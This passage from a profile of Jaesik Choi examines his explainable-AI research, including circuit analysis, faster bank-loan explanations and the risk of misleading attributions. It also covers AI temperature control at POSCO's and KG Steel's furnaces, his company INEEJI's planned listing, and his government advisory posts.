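This experiment does not directly prove that the silenced circuit was responsible for recognizing its concept, although The Asia Business Daily's *Reading AI's Thoughts* presented it as direct proof. The team measured the output score, not whether the network could still detect a flag or a clock. The circuits also start from units that the image activates unusually strongly, so silencing them should do more damage than silencing mostly quiet units. A comparison with equally active units outside the circuits would have been a harder test.

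One example in the paper does test separate circuits. The network had misclassified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Silencing a circuit associated with soccer balls raised the score for the correct breed, and so did doubling the activity of a circuit associated with the dog. Both results are what one would expect if the circuits' labels are right, but they come from a single image.

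The 33 participants in a study rated the circuits 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the image and 4.0 for covering its various concepts. Seventy percent thought the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than an earlier method. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that some strong connections remain hard to interpret and that one concept may be spread over several circuits.

In the full headline of *How Does AI Think?*, KAIST says it is the first to visualize the internal structure behind AI decisions. Kwon and colleagues claim more narrowly that their method is the first to separate fine-grained concepts within an image, and they cite several earlier methods for finding circuits in image networks.

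### Faster explanations for a bank

The group's work with KakaoBank, a South Korean online bank, addresses the amount of computation that explanations require. A bank can explain a loan decision by comparing the applicant with hundreds or thousands of baseline cases, but it has to run its model again for each comparison.

KAIST announced a faster method, ABSQR, which Chanwoo Lee, Youngjin Park and colleagues presented at a conference in November 2025. It relies on many baselines being redundant. For example, if one baseline always gives results halfway between those of two others, running it adds no information. ABSQR uses matrix decompositions to find a small set of baselines that preserves most of the information in the full set. It also groups similar cases and calculates baseline weights in advance, so it can reuse those weights for new cases.

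On standard datasets from five areas, including finance and marketing, ABSQR was 8.5 times faster on average than the same kind of explanation with all baselines, and just over 11 times faster at best. KAIST says that ABSQR kept "up to 93.5%" of the explanation accuracy, but does not give the average or the worst case. This figure measures how well ABSQR reproduces the slower algorithm's explanations, not whether those explanations were right. For a rejected applicant, the worst case matters more than the best, since a small change in the credits could change which reason the bank gives first.

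### Why explain, and when to believe the explanation

Choi argues that people need explanations to use AI safely in high-stakes work. His 2022 slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Connect AI and Human*, open with the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 while its safety driver was watching a TV show. He asks whether we understand how such systems work internally. His commercial argument is that customers can trust an ordinary product based on its specifications and certificates because its behavior is fixed. An AI product acts partly on its own, so they also need explanations of its decisions.

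The Uber crash supports a narrower point, since investigators needed good logs and access to the design to explain it, but no method for explaining neural networks. US investigators used the car's records to establish that its software had detected the woman more than five seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. The software's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

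Choi's legal argument has become stronger since 2022. His slides list a "right to explanation" under the European Union's data protection law, although lawyers disagreed for years about whether the law included that right. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of how their data was actually used to make an automated decision.

In the abstract for his opening lecture at the December 2025 tutorials, Choi calls explainable AI essential for safe and reliable systems in areas such as defense, finance, hiring and autonomous driving. He does not mention South Korea's AI Basic Act there, and only a speaker from NAVER discusses the law in KAIST's program.

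A more practical example in the 2025 keynote is a system that Choi's group and a hospital are developing to predict acute kidney injury within 48 hours. It caught 71 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent for four physicians and 32 percent for two specialists. But only 38 percent of its warnings were correct, so doctors need a way to decide which ones to act on. Choi proposes giving them short medical reasons, such as an abnormal creatinine level, instead of just a ranking of inputs. The comparison with doctors tested only the predictions, not whether such reasons help.

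An explanation could also do harm by looking plausible while misdescribing the model. For example, guided backpropagation, an older method, tends to produce crisp outlines of objects. But when Jeon and colleagues removed the 10 percent of pixels it ranked highest and retrained a network, the network still classified 67.5 percent of images correctly, so the method had mostly marked pixels the network did not need.

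People also can't reliably spot such errors by eye. Jeon and colleagues cite as a strength of their method that its heatmaps fall on the object in the picture, but a network may be using the background. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a butterfly in which the leaf beneath it also received credit. They could find no experimental test to distinguish errors in the model from errors in the explanation. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) warns that misleading explanations could have severe consequences in uses such as medical diagnosis. A convincing but false explanation would also defeat the XAI Center's aim of appropriate trust, because it would make people trust a system more without making the system more reliable.

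Choi and his co-authors largely accept this objection. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto by Luca Longo, Choi and 17 others, lists the evaluation of explanations among the field's open problems and calls for criteria that could show an explanation to be false. According to Choi, the journal Information Fusion published it in June 2024 and it received a best paper award in December 2025. He also helped organize a workshop at ICML in July 2026 on what counts as trustworthy.

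The center's second grant pays for "plug and play" software that puts this reply into practice. The software examines a user's model, runs the explanation methods that suit it, and ranks the results by correctness, consistency across similar inputs, and brevity. Users choose how much weight each criterion gets, so someone who cares most about brevity may see a short explanation ranked above a more accurate one.

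## INEEJI and public office: prediction in heavy industry

Choi began working with manufacturers soon after he arrived in Ulsan. From January 2015 to December 2016, he held a 200-million-won share of a government grant for a project with the city and a local manufacturer, Daedo Techra. His best-known industrial work was for the steelmaker POSCO, which started developing AI for its blast furnaces in 2016.

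### Forecasting the temperature of molten iron

A blast furnace runs day and night. Iron ore and coke, a fuel made from coal, go in at the top, hot air enters through nozzles near the bottom, and molten iron runs out at about 1,500°C. Iron that is too cold flows badly and can block the outlet, while overheating it wastes fuel. Operators can change the hot air or the amount of coal they inject, but the full effect can take hours to appear, so they have to act on how they expect the temperature to change.

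POSCO's *Blast Furnace Anatomy #2* (2019) describes how the company automated temperature control at its No. 2 furnace in Pohang. Workers used to measure the molten iron's temperature every two hours, so the latest reading was on average an hour old. Now a sensor records the temperature continuously, and a deep-learning system predicts it an hour ahead and adjusts the furnace automatically.

To train a model of this kind, engineers pair past sensor readings with the temperature measured an hour later. Training then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the gap between its predictions and the measurements. Temperatures change slowly, so a forecast of "no change" will often be close, and a model must be more accurate than that to be useful. POSCO gives no error figures for its system.

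A model can forecast well and still be a bad guide for choosing settings. Suppose that 10 extra kilograms of coal per ton of iron raise the temperature by 8 degrees, and that operators add this much whenever they expect a fall of 12 degrees. In the records, extra coal will precede a net fall of 4 degrees, so a model trained on them will correctly forecast a lower temperature after the coal goes up. But a controller that used the model to choose the amount of coal would cut the coal just when the furnace was getting cold. Engineers can avoid this by giving the model the signals that the operators were reacting to, by building in known physics, or by making small deliberate changes to the settings and recording what happens.

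Input attribution can help people catch such a mistake. If a forecast is 18 degrees below normal, the method might assign −12 degrees to damp coke, −8 to cooling furnace walls and +2 to everything else. An operator can then check the coke. In the coal example, the method would show that extra coal had lowered the forecast, and an experienced operator would see that the sign was wrong. The explanation would describe the model accurately but mislead people about the furnace, so it is only useful to someone who knows how furnaces behave.

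### What POSCO built and what Choi contributed

POSCO's system handles more than 1,000 types of data. Besides forecasting temperature, it assesses the furnace's condition from cameras at the air nozzles, controls the loading of ore and coke, and estimates the shape of the material that sticks to the furnace walls. POSCO credits "top university researchers across the country" without naming any of them.

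Choi's documented contribution is forecasting the temperature of molten iron with deep learning. His Korean CV lists a plaque that POSCO gave him for this work in July 2017. He was a POSCO steel fellow professor from August 2017 to July 2020, and the company gave him two more awards, for innovation in 2018 and for open collaboration in 2021.

According to POSCO, the smart furnace produced 240 more tons of iron a day and used less energy per ton, though the company does not say how much less. Furnaces of this size typically make between 5,000 and 6,500 tons a day, so the gain would be about 4 to 5 percent. That is a large improvement for a mature process, but the measurement is POSCO's own, and the company does not explain how it made the comparison. POSCO had also introduced continuous measurement, camera analysis and automatic loading, so the total does not show how much the temperature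 forecast contributed.

POSCO has kept using the approach. Yeo reports in *The Future Steelworks Realized* that No. 2 has operated as a smart furnace since 2017, with a worker monitoring the automatic controls. In June 2024, POSCO restarted the much larger No. 4 furnace after a $382 million refit that included a deep-learning system, according to KED Global's *POSCO restarts furnace after upgrade with smart system* (2024). Choi's fellowship had ended almost four years earlier.

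The project brought Choi and POSCO several honors in 2019. In April, Choi received a Prime Minister's Commendation for developing and spreading the smart furnace technology and the Relational Automatic Statistician, his group's program for describing time series. The government designated the furnace technology a national core technology, in May according to his CV and in June according to his homepage. South Korea restricts the export of such technologies because their leak abroad could seriously harm its security or economy. In July, the World Economic Forum added POSCO to its "Lighthouse Factories", a list of plants recognized for their use of new digital technology.

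### A company for other factories

Choi founded INEEJI in January 2019, eight months before he moved to KAIST. The company sells software that analyzes data from industrial processes to predict and optimize them. POSCO's smart furnace had already been running for at least a year when INEEJI was founded, so the company did not build the original system.

Korea East-West Power, a state-owned electricity producer, thanked Choi in April 2019 for a deep-learning method that diagnoses problems in power station boilers. His team won the company's AI competition in December 2020.

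INEEJI raised 5.5 billion won in May 2022 and 11.1 billion won in December 2023, according to Choi's homepage. The total of 16.6 billion won is slightly more than the XAI Center's first government grant. In November 2022, the company won the grand prize in a startup contest in Gyeonggi Province, and with it an award from the Minister of SMEs and Startups.

INEEJI and Choi's university group share people and a subject. Boseon Yoo, a postdoctoral researcher with Choi from 2017 to 2021, is now INEEJI's director of engineering. In his 2022 slides, Choi labels one explanation method "INEEJI/KAIST" and calls it one of the most accurate available.

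Choi's group also still publishes forecasting methods. One of them, *xPatch* (2025), by Artyom Stitsyuk and Choi, splits a time series into a trend and a seasonal part and processes the two separately. It finds the trend by exponential smoothing, which gives recent readings more weight. For example, if the trend is 1,500 degrees and the next reading, 1,480, has a weight of 0.3, the new trend is 0.3 × 1,480 + 0.7 × 1,500 = 1,494 degrees. The remaining −14 degrees goes to the seasonal part. Choi does not list which of the group's methods INEEJI uses in its products.

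### The annealing furnace at KG Steel

INEEJI and KG Steel, a South Korean maker of coated steel sheet, began developing AI control for an annealing furnace at KG Steel's Dangjin plant in 2023, according to 김 (2026) in *KG스틸, 소둔로 AI 제어 확대…연간 LNG비용 7억 절감 추진*. The furnace is part of a galvanizing line and heats steel strip to give it the required properties before it receives a zinc coating.

The difficulty comes when one product follows another. The heat a strip needs is proportional to its thickness, width and speed. A strip 1 millimeter thick and 1.2 meters wide, moving at 2 meters a second, needs nearly 8 megawatts to warm by 700 degrees. A strip 1.2 millimeters thick needs about 9.5 megawatts at the same width and speed. A large furnace cannot adjust instantly, so it has to start before the thicker strip arrives.

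INEEJI's software calculates a target strip temperature and the best control settings in advance, using the current operating conditions and the properties of the next product. Operators see the proposed settings, the expected quality and the purpose of each adjustment on a screen. If the strip's temperature leaves the target range, the software corrects the settings automatically.

The latest version takes about 2 seconds for a calculation that used to take up to 28. If the strip moves at 2 meters a second, 4 meters would pass during a 2-second calculation, compared with 56 meters during a 28-second one. The developers also added more product data to the model and made temperature changes more gradual, in line with the operators' experience.

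KG Steel says the AI's usage rate is about 60 percent and wants to raise it above 80 percent. It expects the increase to save about 700,000 cubic meters of natural gas a year, worth about 700 million won. If savings rise in proportion to use, current use should already be saving about 2.1 million cubic meters a year. KG Steel could check that against its gas bills, adjusted for the amount and type of steel it made, but 김 reports no such comparison.

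The screen also gives operators a modest form of explanation. It shows the purpose of a change and its expected effect, which they can compare with their own judgment. Unlike input attribution, it does not show which inputs led the model to its forecast.

### Forecast, recommendation or control

Industrial AI systems differ in how much they leave to people. Some forecast what will happen, and operators decide what to do about it. Others recommend a setting, which operators can accept or reject. Under automatic control, the software changes the setting itself, so an error can affect the product before anyone notices. The table shows what each installation provides.

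| Installation | Forecast | Recommended setting | Automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| POSCO, Pohang No. 2 | Iron temperature an hour ahead | Not reported | Yes, with a worker monitoring |
| POSCO, Pohang No. 4 | Operating results | Not reported | Yes |
| KG Steel, Dangjin | Expected quality | Yes, on screen | Yes, with AI use at about 60 percent |
| INEEJI's cement and Japanese steel customers | Yes | Optimization, without details | Not reported |

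The last row comes from 진 (2026), in *인이지, 내년 '초격차 기술 특례'로 코스닥 두드린다*, a report from a Seoul trade show in October 2026. INEEJI counts South Korea's six largest cement makers among its customers, including Ssangyong C&E and Asia Cement, and also supplies steelmakers in Japan. Cement suits this software because its kilns also run continuously at very high temperatures, and operators often have to wait for laboratory results to learn whether the product is good. A customer count does not show how many kilns use the software, how often operators follow it or how much fuel it saves.

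### The certificate and the planned listing

In March 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT confirmed that INEEJI holds a national strategic technology, which Choi's homepage describes as predictive explainable AI. Choi writes that INEEJI was the first AI company to receive this status. The status identifies companies working on technologies that the government wants to promote, unlike the 2019 "national core technology" label, which protects a technology from leaking abroad.

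Companies apply for the certificate, and the ministry reviews the applications with the Korea Institute of S&T Evaluation and Planning, a government research-evaluation body. Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Confirms 'AI Heart Disease Diagnosis Technology'* (2025), which covers a later round, shows that the ministry can recognize a company either for possessing and managing a strategic technology or for researching and developing one. INEEJI's certificate is of the first kind, which means officials accepted that the company has a technology in a category the government considers strategic. The certificate does not measure fuel savings at a customer's plant or establish whether the software's explanations are correct.

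The status may help INEEJI go public. The company plans to list in 2027 on KOSDAQ, South Korea's technology-heavy stock market, and has chosen NH Investment & Securities to manage the listing. According to 진, it is aiming for a special track with lower technology-evaluation requirements for companies with advanced or strategic national technologies. The March 2025 certificate is presumably part of its case for qualifying.

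### Public offices

Choi has advised the government throughout his time at INEEJI. The table lists his main public posts, with dates from his Korean CV and, for the last post, his homepage. The Korea Exchange, which runs KOSDAQ, is a company, but its listing committee has a public function.

| Dates | Body | Role |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to December 2020 | Ministry of Economy and Finance, innovative growth group | Member for platforms and AI |
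| April 2020 to March 2021 | Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution | Chair, AI research and development subcommittee |
| January 2021 to December 2022 | Presidential Advisory Council on Science and Technology | Review member, information technology convergence |
| January 2023 to October 2024 | Presidential Committee on Digital Platform Government | Member, AI and data division |
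| January 2023 to January 2025 | Ministry of Trade, Industry and Energy, industrial digital transformation committee | Member, expert committee |
| April 2023 to March 2025 | Army development advisory committee | Member, innovation division |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | Korea Exchange, KOSDAQ listing committee | Review member |
| January to December 2025 | Korea Fund of Funds, investment strategy committee | Adviser |
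| November 2025 to present | National AI Strategy Committee | Member and leader of the manufacturing AI task force |

All these posts overlap with his job as INEEJI's chief executive, and three are close to the company's interests. The KOSDAQ committee reviews companies that want to list on the market INEEJI hopes to join, the Fund of Funds puts public money into venture capital funds, and the task force deals with the industry INEEJI sells to.

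Choi lists these roles openly, but does not say what conflict-of-interest rules applied or whether he ever recused himself from a decision. The overlap alone is not evidence of wrongdoing. His term on the KOSDAQ committee also ended in December 2025, before the year INEEJI plans to list.

Choi's current post is at the center of national AI policy. The National AI Strategy Committee marked its first anniversary in September 2026. 박 (2026), in *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차*, reports that its vice chair, Ha Jung-woo, said the first year laid the groundwork for a shift to AI. Ha now wants policies whose effects people notice, for example in how the government handles taxes and public complaints.

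Choi's homepage lists his appointment to lead the manufacturing task force but none of its proposals. The government announced a manufacturing plan in June 2026. According to 안 (2026), in *'제조AI'에 국가 역량 집결…"데이터 모으고 AI모델 만들어 제조업 육성" [메가프로젝트]*, the plan includes a national system for managing and using factory data, an AI model specialized for manufacturing, and clusters around industrial complexes to help smaller manufacturers adopt AI. It is unclear how much of the plan, if any, came from Choi's task force.

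Pooling data from similar wells helped Choi's groundwater forecasts, and sharing data could help factories in much the same way, especially with faults too rare for one factory to learn from. However, factories differ in their equipment and materials, and competitors have reasons to keep their process data private.

### Why buying AI is not enough

On July 15, 2026, Choi gave the opening lecture at a summer forum for business leaders on the island of Jeju. This was apparently the Federation of Korean Industries' CEO Summer Forum. Lee (2026), in *'AI's future hinges on smarter users, better chips, new business models'*, places that forum at the same hotel the next day. According to 이데일리's *최재식 교수 "AI시대, 조직문화부터 인재전략 혁신해야"* (2026), Choi argued that adopting AI does not by itself make a company more productive. He said companies that use AI models also have to change how they manage performance,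 and should change their organizational culture and how they hire and develop staff.

KG Steel's experience supports the first part of this argument. Three years after the project began, the company still expects substantial savings just from using the AI more. If a system cuts fuel use by 5 percent while running, a plant that runs it 60 percent of the time saves only 3 percent. Operators would have little reason to hand over control if managers judged them on avoiding defects but not on saving fuel.

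But low use can also result from problems with the software. Choi places much of the responsibility on the customer, while most of the changes 김 describes at Dangjin were to the product: faster calculations, more data about each strip, and control that behaves more like an experienced operator.
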